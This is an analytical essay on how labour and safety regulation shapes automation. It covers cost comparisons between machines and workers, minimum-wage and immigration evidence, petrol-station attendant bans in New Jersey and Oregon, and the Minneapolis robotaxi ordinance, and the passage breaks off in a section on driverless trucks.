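The most recent narrowing has more to do with graduates doing worse. Their unemployment rate rose by half a percentage point to 2.8% in the year to September 2025, while rates for other groups rose little or not at all, according to Bloomberg's *One in Four Unemployed Americans Has a College Degree, Most Ever* (2025). Yet graduates still got most of the new jobs. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that workers without a four-year degree received 24% of job growth between February 2025 and January 2026. This is compatible with the loss of white-collar jobs, because many graduates work outside offices, for example on hospital wards.

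In UnHerd (2026), Dustin Guastella, a Teamsters union official in Philadelphia, rejects the idea of a boom, arguing that non-graduates can find work more easily than before but that the work is as likely as ever to pay badly. More than a third of the jobs employers added in August 2026 were in restaurants and bars. Graduates earn on average 62% more a week than hourly-paid workers, and the education gap in pay is wider than it was twenty years ago.

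Guastella is right that low unemployment does not mean good pay. The twenty-year comparison is weaker evidence, because it covers a long period before AI could have had any effect, and Guastella concedes that the graduate pay premium has "crumbled" in the last five years. Manual workers have gained ground relative to graduates in that time, but Guastella disputes, with some justification, that they did so through large pay rises.

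### Three causes of a tight market for manual work

Commentators often treat the strong market for manual workers as a result of AI replacing office staff. At least two other things were happening at once. Technology companies were building data centres, which need electricians and other trades, and lower immigration was reducing the supply of workers. Each would affect jobs and pay differently if nothing else changed:

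| Change | Manual jobs | Pay for manual work |
|---|---|---|
| People who cannot get office jobs look for manual ones | More | Lower |
| AI makes office work cheaper, and customers spend the savings on physical work | More | Higher |
| Companies build data centres | More, mainly in the trades | Higher, mainly in the trades |
| Fewer immigrants arrive | Fewer | Higher |

A fall in office hiring helps manual workers only if the savings from AI lead to more spending on physical work. Building data centres can also raise manual workers' employment and pay, even if AI has replaced no office workers, but that gain will fade when construction slows. Lower immigration could cause a shortage of roofers even without AI.

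Nobody has divided the recent gains among their separate causes, so the share that comes from automation is unknown. Nordqvist reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects electricity demand from AI and data centres to create work for electricians. Guastella also credits data centres, as well as public spending on infrastructure and a wave of retirements, but expects neither the investment nor the retirements to last. The Wall Street Journal article mentions retirements and falling immigration as reasons for the shortage of skilled tradespeople, but doesn't estimate the effect of either.

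### Licensed trades and low-skilled workers

Pay has risen most clearly in the skilled trades, many of which require a licence. Guastella reports a 30% rise over four years but does not say whether that figure is adjusted for inflation. Low-skilled workers have found jobs more easily, but there is little sign that their pay has risen by a similar amount.

Official forecasts show a similar split between pay and job numbers. In figures Nordqvist collects, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the United States will add 75,900 jobs for electricians and 34,500 for plumbers and pipefitters between 2025 and 2035. It expects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides, over seven times as many as both trades together, mainly because of an ageing population and a preference for care at home, not AI. The bureau expects low-skilled jobs in food preparation to fall by 3% because restaurants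 are buying vegetables already washed and cut in factories, so these jobs can disappear even if restaurants don't use robots.

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey, that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A delivery driver who loses a job to automation, for example, would probably need to qualify before wiring data centres. More than 70% of declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, including transport, warehouse, office support and retail work.

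People often cite AI exposure scores as evidence that manual jobs are safe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published on 27 August 2026, sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The bureau combined three studies of what AI could in theory help with and two of what people use it for, then grouped occupations by rank. Housekeeping cleaners and firefighters have low exposure, while web developers and customer-service representatives have very high exposure.

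The bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of jobs, pay or adoption. Most of the underlying measures concern language models, and the theoretical ones assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so, like Gao and Huang's scores, they provide almost no information about cleaning robots. A high score also doesn't imply decline, since, according to TechInformed, the bureau expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7% over the decade, twice the rate for all jobs.

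### Regulation in the employment data

None of these figures isolates an effect of regulation. Autor and Dorn sorted areas by routine work, Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted them by exposure to robots, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations by their tasks. None of them recorded which machines a law had delayed or banned. Licensing may account for part of the rise in electricians' pay by limiting how quickly newcomers can enter the trade, but the pay figures do not distinguish that effect from the demand for data centres. To isolate the effect of regulation, a researcher would need to compare places with similar machines and demand but different rules.

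At an estimated loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, a law that had kept 1,000 robots out of American factories might have preserved roughly 3,300 jobs. That calculation applies only to robots that factories would otherwise have bought.

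## How rules change the cost of machines and of workers

Whether a firm would have bought a robot without a rule depends largely on a comparison of hourly costs. Automating saves money when

m + s·v + F/H + L(machine) < w + L(worker)

On the right, w is the worker's full hourly cost, including the wage, payroll taxes and paid holidays. On the left, m is the machine's hourly running cost, including a share of its purchase price. The supervision ratio s is the number of human supervisors per machine, and v is the hourly cost of each supervisor. F is the fixed cost of approval and compliance, which the firm spreads over H hours of machine work.

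L stands for expected liability, the chance of a harmful accident in an hour multiplied by what the responsible party would have to pay. If a machine causes one accident in a million hours and each accident costs its owner $5 million, L adds $5 to the machine's hourly cost. Employers also pay for accidents that their staff cause, so only the difference between the machine's liability and the worker's affects the choice between them.

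The governance cost is what supervision, approval, compliance, record-keeping and liability add to the cost of using a machine. It includes only the supervision that the law requires beyond what a firm might choose anyway because machines sometimes fail.

The formula assumes that the machine and the worker do the same amount of work in an hour. If a robot takes 90 minutes to clean a floor that a worker cleans in an hour, every hourly cost on the left side of the formula goes up by half.

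### An invented example

Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour and a machine that can do the same job costs $12 an hour to run. Getting the machine approved, where the law requires it, costs $20 million. Liability costs are the same for both, so they don't affect the comparison.

| What the law requires | Calculation | Machine's cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | $12.00 |
| One remote supervisor at $30 for ten machines | 12 + 0.1 × 30 | $15.00 |
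| Remote supervisor, and approval spread over 40 million hours | 12 + 3 + 0.50 | $15.50 |
| Remote supervisor, and approval spread over 2 million hours | 12 + 3 + 10 | $25.00 |
| One person on board each machine at $16 | 12 + 16 | $28.00 |

The remote supervisor earns more than the worker but adds only $3 an hour to the cost of each machine, because one supervisor watches ten machines. The machine stays cheaper than the worker as long as each supervisor watches at least three. With two machines per supervisor, each machine costs $27 an hour, which is more than the worker costs.

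An attendant on board adds $16 to the cost of the machine, which makes it more expensive than the worker. The firm saves only $9 in pay, the difference between what the worker and the attendant earn, and that is less than the $12 the machine costs. If the attendant had to earn as much as the worker, even a free machine would save nothing. The firm would buy a machine only if it did more or better work than the person it replaced.

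Ravindran and colleagues collect industry price guides for Indian call centres, which put a human agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed voice AI at 4 to 9. At the midpoints, a company that had to pay one agent to listen in on every two AI calls would spend 13.5 rupees a minute, compared with 14 for a human agent alone, a saving that would hardly justify the switch. This example is from office work, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot in a warehouse.

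### Why fixed costs favour large firms

With remote supervision, the $12 machine saves $10 an hour before approval costs. A firm needs more than 2 million machine hours to recover the $20 million cost of approval. If each machine runs 4,000 hours a year for five years, the firm needs more than 100 machines. Approval would add $33 to the hourly cost of each machine for a cleaning contractor with 30 machines, and 50 cents for a national chain with 2,000.

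If a manufacturer can get a model approved once for all its customers, the contractor pays only a small part of the $20 million through the purchase price. If every operator needs its own approval instead, the contractor probably keeps its cleaners, although it may then lose business to the chain.

Fixed costs also stop protecting workers from replacement once the firm has paid those costs. The firm can't recover its $20 million, so when it considers adding another machine, it compares the machine's $15 with the worker's $25. Supervision costs, however, recur with every hour of work. A large approval fee can keep machines out of a small market indefinitely, but in a large or growing market it mostly affects which companies own them.

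In the economist Mileni Munari's model, larger firms automate more tasks because they spread a fixed cost over more output. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments*, found that US plants with robots were larger than plants without them. But installing a robot and redesigning the work around it are fixed costs too, so large plants would probably have more robots even without regulation.

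### How long a cost can hold a machine back

An hourly governance cost may delay automation or block it altogether. In another invented example, a worker costs $35 an hour and a machine costs $60, but the machine's cost falls by 20% a year. If governance adds a constant g dollars an hour, the two options cost the same after t years, where

60 × 0.8^t + g = 35

The table also gives the result for a machine whose cost falls by only 5% a year, roughly the average fall in industrial robot prices over the past three decades.

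| Governance cost per hour | Years until the machine is cheaper, cost falling 20% a year | Years until the machine is cheaper, cost falling 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| $10 | 3.9 | 17.1 |
| $30 | 11.1 | 48.4 |
| $35 | Never | Never |

At the faster pace, the first $10 of governance cost delays the machine by a year and a half, and the next $20 delays it by another seven years. The delay grows unevenly because the machine's cost has to fall to what is left of the $35 after the firm pays for governance, and each halving of that remainder adds 3.1 years. If governance costs the full $35, nothing is left, and no fall in the machine's cost is enough.

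When the machine's cost falls by 5% a year, the same rules delay automation for much longer. A $30 governance cost then delays it by about 38 years, nearly a whole working life. So a rule that barely delays the use of software could delay the use of a slowly improving robot for decades.

The word "never" is also correct only if wages stay flat. If the worker's cost rises by 2% a year while the governance cost stays at $35, the machine becomes cheaper after about nine and a half years. To block the machine permanently, the governance cost has to rise with wages. A fee fixed in dollars won't unless somebody keeps raising it, but the cost of a mandatory attendant probably will, because it is a wage.

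Machines can also become more expensive. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, above the cost of many offshore agents, as data-centre costs rise and vendors stop subsidising their prices. Some rules raise the cost of machines without mentioning them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) found less use of AI where regulation limited competition among important suppliers. They suggest that such regulation makes energy and communications more expensive, among other things.

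The same study gives some idea of how governance costs compare with other obstacles, because firms in the underlying survey reported what stood in the way of using AI. Low adoption was most closely associated with a lack of data, a lack of expertise and systems that didn't fit the business, and this link grew stronger over the period. Concerns about legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy were also associated with lower adoption, but that link weakened. The survey covers AI in general, not robots, and firms that use more AI may notice more problems with it. Still, the results give little support to the idea that legal concerns are the main obstacle to AI use in European firms.

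### Minimum wages

Governments also raise the cost of workers. In the example with a $30 governance cost and a machine whose cost falls by 20% a year, a law that raises the worker's cost from $35 to $40 shortens the wait for automation from 11.1 years to 8. If the governance cost is $35, the same law means that automation is delayed by 11.1 years instead of being blocked permanently. A government that regulates machines to protect jobs can therefore undo some of that protection by making workers more expensive.

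Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used American survey data from 1980 to 2015 to test whether raising the minimum wage reduces the share of jobs that are automatable. They studied people with no more than a high-school education and called a job automatable if it ranked in the top third for routine tasks. They compared how the share of automatable jobs changed as states raised their minimum wages at different times. A 10% increase in the minimum wage lowered that share by about 1% overall and 1.8% in manufacturing. These changes are small: an average share of 30% would fall to 29.7%, and manufacturing's 41% would fall to 40.3%.

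After an increase, low-skilled workers in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work, especially the oldest and youngest, women, and Black workers. Some higher-skilled workers in the same industries seem to have gained, perhaps because employers needed people to look after the new machines.

Lordan and Neumark have no data on machines, so some of these jobs may have disappeared for other reasons. Their definition of an automatable job also leaves out much manual work, because a job's score falls as its physical tasks become less predictable. It counts a machinist's job as automatable but not a taxi driver's. They also describe a study by Aaronson and Phelan, which found that minimum-wage increases were followed by job losses in routine mental work, such as a cashier's, but not in routine manual work. Taken alone, this research is weak evidence that minimum wages bring robots into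 manual jobs.

Better evidence comes from direct records of robot purchases. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues, links data on manufacturers to customs records from 1992 to 2021. According to Fortune (2026), the sample has about 240,000 firms, and the researchers counted a firm as a robot user from the time it began importing robots. They compared similar firms on either side of state borders, where the minimum wage changes abruptly but most other conditions don't. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average, so about 108 firms adopted robots where 100 otherwise would have. The method would miss a firm that bought a Japanese robot from an American dealer.

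Results from other countries are mixed. In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues found that higher minimum wages increased robot imports between 2001 and 2012, particularly in large firms and labour-intensive industries. Firms that used robots also later employed more people, though this doesn't show what happened to workers at their competitors. Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, and Akgündüz, Aytun and Cilasun found no significant effect on robot adoption by manufacturers. One possible reason is that workers can still cost less than machines after a large wage rise, for example if a worker's cost rises from $6 to $8 an hour but a machine costs $12 an hour.

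A higher minimum wage could even slow automation where the law requires a person on board. In the first example, suppose the attendant's $16 is the legal minimum. Raising the minimum to $18 increases the machine's cost from $28 to $30 but leaves the worker's $25 unchanged.

### The end of the bracero programme

Limits on immigration can make workers scarce without setting a wage. From 1942, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farms hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, for a season at a time. The programme eventually supplied almost half a million workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, mainly to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

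Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether ending the bracero program for Mexican farm workers raised farm wages. They used archival records of where braceros had worked to compare states that had relied on them with states that hadn't. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. For a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, a standard model predicts that wages would have risen by about 12% if farmers had changed nothing else, and by about 3% if they had bought more of their existing kinds of equipment.

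Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost many braceros than in the others, and the data are precise enough to reject both predictions. Farms there didn't hire noticeably more Americans either. Unauthorised migrants also don't seem to have replaced the braceros at first. More than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and arrests at the border didn't rise much in the next few years.

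Tomatoes provide the clearest explanation. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them. When the bracero programme ended, California's growers adopted them rapidly. Growers in Ohio, which lost no braceros, did not. The cost of the machine capped harvest pay, as computing costs cap pay in Restrepo's model.

Farmers growing asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues examined six of these crops, and production of five fell sharply and stayed low. Making labour scarce didn't lead to new machines for these crops, at least not quickly, or to better-paid picking jobs.

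Voting records in Congress suggest that the new machines didn't end the bracero programme by making growers indifferent to its survival. Representatives of states that depended on braceros kept voting for the programme, while support collapsed among those from states that didn't use them. The evidence on machines rests on a handful of crops and is weaker than the evidence on wages, but the timing in California is hard to explain unless the end of the programme led growers to adopt machines.

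Madsen Pirie, in the Adam Smith Institute's *Robots and AI will replace cheap, low-skilled labour*, expects something similar if Britain restricts low-skilled immigration, with more automation, possibly higher wages, and more expensive services. The bracero episode supports his forecast of more automation for jobs that machines already on the market can do, but not his suggestion that wages may rise.

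### Rules on dismissal

Laws that make it hard to dismiss staff can either encourage or discourage automation. They make hiring riskier and staffing less flexible, which gives firms a reason to use machines instead. But they also make it expensive for a firm to dismiss the workers it wants to replace with machines.

In *Robots and Labor Regulation*, Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) studied eight non-service industries in eighteen European countries and the United States. They scored each country's 2006 dismissal law from 0 to 1 on nine measures and compared the average with growth in robots per worker over the next ten years. Countries with stricter laws added fewer robots per worker, but the effect shrank to roughly zero in industries with a lot of capital relative to sales. Traverso and colleagues suggest that workers who are hard to dismiss have more bargaining power when a stoppage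 would leave expensive equipment idle, which gives owners in these industries an extra reason to want robots.

Only laws that restrict the grounds for dismissal had a significant effect, while laws that merely prescribe a dismissal procedure did not.

Presidente (2017), by contrast, reported that stricter employment protection went with more investment in industrial robots, especially in industries with large swings in business, where a firm may want to cut back quickly. Neither result is conclusive, because countries with strict dismissal laws differ from the rest in many other ways. Traverso and colleagues also couldn't observe how firms responded to a reform, because the laws in their sample hardly changed over the decade.

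*Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) compares manufacturers in five European countries that sharply loosened their rules on temporary contracts between 2000 and 2016 with manufacturers in thirteen other countries. After these reforms, among firms that introduced anything new, the share that changed only their production methods fell by 10 percentage points, or 35%, and more firms brought out new products. Firms that could easily hire temporary workers apparently had less reason to look for ways to do without them. The study measures automation only roughly, because new production methods include software and delivery systems as well as robots.

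These findings are easier to reconcile if hiring costs and dismissal costs affect different decisions. Restrictions on temporary contracts make future hours of work more expensive, which favours machines. Dismissal costs make it more expensive to replace people a firm already employs. Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, a Dutch article on dismissal law and AI, puts the cost of restructuring in the Netherlands at about 2.6 years of labour costs for each worker involved. For the $25 worker in the first example, at 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $130,000. Spread over five years of the machine's work at the same hours, it adds $13 an hour to the cost of the $12 machine, which cancels the saving from replacing the worker.

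Canton also examined 12,096 firms and found that those in countries with stricter rules on collective dismissal were less likely to use AI. Each additional point of strictness was associated with a probability of using AI about 9.5 percentage points lower. Canton found no significant link for cloud computing, which firms can usually add without reorganising work. This fits the idea that dismissal costs discourage firms from adopting AI. But the link was just as strong for digital security, and installing a firewall seems unlikely to require dismissals. Some other difference between the countries may therefore explain part of the result.

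The international differences were greatest among large firms. Canton argues that large firms have the most existing jobs to rearrange, whereas a young firm can build its work around the new technology. Dismissal costs differ in this way from approval costs, which burden small firms most. Dismissal costs also protect current employees better than they protect the occupation, because an employer can avoid them by waiting for people to retire and then buying machines, and a robotaxi company entering a new city has no taxi drivers to dismiss.

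## Rules that require a person to be present

A presence rule is a law or agreement that requires a person to be on site or on board while a machine does the task. Train, cockpit and dock crews have all worked under such rules. Unlike dismissal law, a presence rule can hold back a robotaxi company that is new to a city.

In the cost comparison above, such a rule fixes the supervision ratio at one person per machine. Engineers can lower the machine's running cost but not the attendant's pay. Attendants also work in shifts, so a company that runs a robotaxi around the clock needs about three of them a day for each car.

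The rule protects the number of jobs, but not their wages or the skill they require. If self-driving equipment cost $6 an hour instead of the $12 in the earlier example, a taxi company could replace its $25 drivers with $16 attendants and save $3 an hour. It would employ as many people as before, but each would cost it 36% less. Almost anyone with a licence might qualify as an attendant, because the job wouldn't require the skill to drive through snow at rush hour.

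### The Minneapolis ordinance

The Minneapolis proposal of September 2026 would have required a human monitor to be present and set a minimum wage for monitors. Companies would also have needed a licence from the city, and the rules would have taken effect in October 2027.

Waymo had been testing fewer than ten cars in the area since November 2025, all with a driver in the front seat, and had not yet carried paying passengers. The ordinance would have permanently required a driver in each car. Rogelberg writes that no other American city had proposed a similar measure, but the Boston proposal of October 2025 would also have required a safety operator in every vehicle.

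Council member Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, wanted to protect the city's thousands of rideshare drivers. Her colleague Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings locally, while money spent on Waymo rides goes to Silicon Valley, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Wonsley also raised safety concerns, citing Waymo cars in other cities that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. The city also had no rules of its own for driverless cars. Minnesota's driving laws generally assume that a driver is present and responsible, and state legislators had drafted regulations for driverless cars but not passed any.

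At the public hearing on 22 September, rideshare drivers said they feared for their income. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, described drivers who suddenly cancelled rides and said an autonomous car might be a better choice. Another resident, who uses the self-driving features of her Tesla most of the time, said the car had once tried to steer her into a 15-foot ditch near roadworks. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) adds that the council expected a staff report in October on some of the questions about safety and job losses.

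The council probably voted without that report. A committee advanced the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 on 29 September, and the full council approved it on 1 October. Mayor Jacob Frey, who wanted the state to take the lead, vetoed it. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Frey calling it "a back door ban" that would invite the state to overrule the city. It was unclear whether the city had the legal power to make such rules. The council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley promised to try again, and the council in neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of safety, data-sharing and worker protections, MPR News reports.

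Waymo's description of the ordinance as a "de facto ban" is plausible, though the company has an interest in saying so. The ordinance didn't stop its cars from driving themselves, but Waymo would have had to pay for a person in the driver's seat as well as the sensors and computers, while competing with Uber and Lyft drivers whose cars don't need that equipment. At least one council leader, Vice President Aisha Chughtai, would have welcomed an actual ban. Before the ordinance appeared, she told the Star Tribune, in *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*, that the city shouldn't allow experiments with driverless vehicles on its residents.

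### Drivers, passengers and competitors

Pressure for rules that require a person to be present comes from several sources. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a proposal to allow more automated vehicles outside New York City. Rogelberg reports that union leaders are still pushing to contain the robotaxi fleets, and the Pew poll found that many passengers are uneasy too.

For commercial reasons, Uber has also lobbied for a rule that would require any robotaxi operator to offer rides with human drivers as well. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes this lobbying in New Jersey and Washington, D.C. It sometimes put Uber on the same side as 32BJ SEIU, a New York service workers' union. The union's president, Manny Pastreich, said the pressure had helped delay the next stages of the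 robotaxi rollout, but he didn't count on Uber's support lasting.

Uber has a financial motive, because it earns no commission when passengers book directly with Waymo. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now depends on partners for the technology, whereas Waymo owns its technology and can take bookings through its own app.

In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot. Unlike a rule requiring a monitor in every car, this quota would let an operator offer 15 rides without a driver for every 85 with one, and the drivers would drive the cars themselves instead of monitoring automated ones. Uber already has drivers, while Waymo would have to recruit some or work through a company that has them.

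Competitors also pushed for an older New Jersey rule. In the 1940s a small petrol station began letting customers fill their own tanks at a lower price. Larger stations petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs, and the state has prohibited self-service since 1949, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026).

### Petrol stations as a test case

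Bans on self-service petrol are the best-measured presence rules for low-paid work. They are an imperfect match for a robotaxi rule because self-service customers take over part of the attendant's job, while passengers in a driverless taxi do no work. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, estimate that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump.

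Most state bans on self-service gasoline didn't last. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) reports that 23 states prohibited self-service in 1968, but only New Jersey and Oregon still did by 1992. New Jersey's ban is now 77 years old, but because it is the most durable example, it is weak evidence that rules requiring a person to be present are permanent.

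The bans also mattered little at first. The earliest known self-service station opened in Los Angeles in 1947. In 1969 only about 1% of American stations had self-service pumps, although more than half the states allowed them. Basker and colleagues suggest that the oil shocks of the 1970s made drivers keener to save a few cents, and that newer cars needed fewer checks of oil and belts. The bans began to matter once stations wanted to offer self-service. Between 1977 and 1992, about 70% of pumps were self-service in places without a ban, compared with under 5% in places with one.

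### Jobs and pay under the bans

In May 2023 New Jersey had 8,910 service attendants, and their share of the state's employment was 3.48 times the national share, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At the national share the state would have had about 2,560, so its ban on self-service gasoline may account for roughly 6,350 jobs. Oregon had 5,950 attendants, whose share of employment was 5.02 times the national share. That is about 4,760 more than it would have had at the national share. The estimates for both states are approximate because the occupation also includes people who service cars and boats.

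The gain in total employment is probably smaller. *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012), by the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, compared Oregon with Washington, a similar neighbour without a ban. It found that Oregon's petrol stations employed about 2,400 more people than they would have at Washington's rate per resident. That is half the number of extra attendants in the 2023 data. The years differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that stations without attendants employ more people in their shops. Johnson and Romeo found that the bans slowed the spread of convenience stores at petrol stations, so some attendant jobs may replace shop jobs.

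There is no sign that the bans raised pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attendants in New Jersey earned an average of $11.86 an hour in May 2020, about 10% less than in Texas, which had no ban. By 2023 they earned $16.04, about 1% more than in Texas. Living costs and the mix of work differ between the two states, but a rule that made attendants valuable should have raised their pay more clearly. The ban created thousands of jobs that need almost no training, so it seems to have added work paid at or near the legal minimum.

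The work also became narrower. Attendants once checked oil, repaired flat tyres and handed out road maps. New Jersey's regulations now describe an attendant as someone who pumps fuel and prevents others from pumping it.

A law that requires gas stations to have attendants doesn't keep the number of jobs constant. New Jersey lost about 12% of its attendants between 2020 and 2023, though its ban on self-service hadn't changed. Employment can still fall if stations close or can't find people to take the job.

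### The cost to drivers

In 2018 Oregon began to allow self-service at gas stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) measures the ban's effect by comparing prices at stations in those counties with prices in more populous counties, before and after the change. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Melo reports that prices fell by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon. The head of a New Jersey retailers' association had predicted savings of 15 cents or more. Oregon's state economists had put the ban's cost at 3 to 5 cents, which they considered an upper bound.

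These estimates give a rough cost per job in New Jersey if the state has six million drivers who each buy 656 gallons a year, the national average that Melo uses. The last column assumes that only half of the 6,350 extra attendants' jobs add to total employment, as the Oregon comparison suggests.

| Effect on price per gallon | Total cost per year | Cost per attendant's job | Cost per additional job |
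|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $118 million | $18,600 | $37,200 |
| 4.4 cents | $173 million | $27,300 | $54,500 |
| 15 cents | $590 million | $93,000 | $186,000 |

Melo's estimate looks about right for New Jersey. The average attendant there earned $33,360 a year in 2023, so 6,350 of them cost about $212 million in wages, or 5.4 cents a gallon. At 15 cents, drivers would pay nearly three times an attendant's wage for each job, which is hard to believe unless the ban greatly raises stations' other costs. Melo expects an effect above 4.4 cents in New Jersey because labour costs more there than in rural Oregon.

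Drivers can stay in a warm car while an attendant fills the tank, which at 4.4 cents a gallon costs each of them about $29 a year. Few people will campaign against such a small charge, while thousands of attendants would lose their jobs if the ban on self-service were lifted. In 2019 Governor Phil Murphy said that trying to reverse the ban would be "political suicide", according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*. The cost of a monitor in every robotaxi would be far more noticeable. One attendant can serve dozens of cars in a shift, but each taxi would need its own monitor, and its passengers would have to cover the whole wage.

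### How Oregon relaxed its rule

Oregon relaxed its attendant requirement when stations could no longer find staff. In 2022 the state had 596 vacancies for attendants, up from 200 in 2017, and employers described 93% of them as difficult to fill, according to Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024). A station that couldn't hire a required attendant had to close its pumps, so the rule had begun to threaten the stations as well as protect jobs.

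The 2023 law kept part of the old requirement. Outside the rural counties, stations may convert only half of their pumps to self-service and must staff the rest. Dacia Grayber, who chaired the committee handling the bill, said the bill had received a hearing only because of this condition. Reason's *Oregon Partially Repeals Ban on Adults Fueling Their Own Cars* quotes her as saying, "We're not in the business of jobs destruction." Stations must also charge the same price at both kinds of pump, according to KERO's *All of Oregon can now pump their own gas*, so customers save no money by pumping their own gas.

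So far the number of attendants' jobs has not fallen. Wagedex's *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants in Oregon*, which republishes federal data, lists 6,080 jobs for May 2024, slightly more than a year earlier. One year is too short to judge the new law, and stations with unfilled vacancies could offer self-service without dismissing anyone. UFCW Local 555, a union with members in grocery stores, wants to reverse the change because it expects job losses.

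### One person for several machines

Other rules require only one person for several machines, so they preserve more of the savings from automation. By 2015 four Spanish regions required every petrol station to have at least one employee present during opening hours. Employers, unions and consumer groups had campaigned for this together, citing safety, jobs and access for disabled people. A station with eight pumps can meet such a rule with one cashier, so the rule prevents unstaffed stations but doesn't bring back pump attendants.

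In 2025 Long Beach, California, began requiring large grocery stores and pharmacies to have one employee for every three self-checkout stations. How much labour a shop still saves depends on how quickly its customers scan. If they take twice as long as a cashier, three stations do the work of one and a half cashiers, and the shop saves a third of the labour. If they take three times as long, it saves nothing. Some supermarkets in the city responded by closing their self-checkout lanes, which could mean more work for cashiers or only longer queues.

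### Telling a safety rule from a jobs rule

Supporters of presence rules usually cite both safety and jobs. The Week's *Oregon lifts ban on drivers pumping their own gas* reports that Oregon's 1951 statute referred to fire hazards and toxic fumes. According to the Independent Institute, the state's reasons also included crime and wet weather. The safety argument may have been sound at first, because early pumps were harder to use. Today it is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers only half the pumps, since petrol is as dangerous at one pump as at another. Grayber defended the requirement as a way to save jobs.

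Researchers could test the safety argument directly by repeating Melo's comparison with fires and injuries in place of prices. If accidents rose in the rural counties after 2018 but not elsewhere in Oregon, attendants had been preventing some of them.

The way to test whether a monitor makes robotaxis safer is to run the same cars on the same streets with and without one, and to count how often they block ambulances or pass stopped school buses as well as how often they crash. The debate tends to rest on the wrong comparison, between robotaxis and cars with human drivers. Waymo's defenders cite studies, including one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which its cars crash less often. That is a good argument against banning robotaxis, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would make them safer still. A person at the wheel could have moved some of the Waymo cars that blocked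 San Francisco streets during a power cut in 2025. Remote staff or a roadside crew might do the same for less money, and a council concerned only with safety would accept either if it worked as well.

A rule's wording can also suggest whether it is meant to protect safety or jobs. A safety rule would normally specify what the monitor must be able to do and let the requirement lapse once the machine has a good enough record. A jobs rule is more likely to set pay and track employment. The Minneapolis ordinance had features of both, since it covered access to the brakes as well as a minimum wage. Text from the Minnesota House of Representatives suggests a similar mix, pairing a licensed "human safety operator" with an advisory board on the "labor and small business impact" of commercial autonomous vehicles.

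Who supports a rule is weaker evidence. An opinion article in Reason cites a count in which labour unions made up 78% of the organisations opposing autonomous vehicles and spent nearly 70% of the lobbying money. Unions want to protect jobs, but a rule they favour could still prevent accidents, just as Waymo's cars could be safe even though Waymo profits from saying so.

With self-checkout, the shop bears the cost of theft and can hire more staff whenever that would save it money. Theft alone therefore gives a city little reason to set staffing levels. The safety argument is stronger if thieves threaten staff, because a shop may give too little weight to a risk that falls on its workers. Evidence that assaults fell in Long Beach shops after the city's rule took effect, relative to similar shops in nearby cities, would support the safety argument.

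## Permits, safety approval and rules written for human operators

A law can restrict the use of a machine without explicitly requiring a human worker. It may require a company to obtain a permit or certificate, or pass a test, before using the machine. An old rule may also be an obstacle because it was written for a human operator, such as a driver who can climb down from the cab. Driverless trucks in the United States have faced both obstacles. Each state writes its own traffic law, so the same truck has been legal in Texas and illegal in California.

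### The early permissive states

In 2017 Texas passed a law that lets a vehicle drive itself on public roads with nobody inside if it can obey traffic law, is insured and has a recording device. Arizona's rules were similarly permissive. In December 2021 the San Diego company TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody on board, although other vehicles escorted it. Two years later TuSimple was closing its American business.

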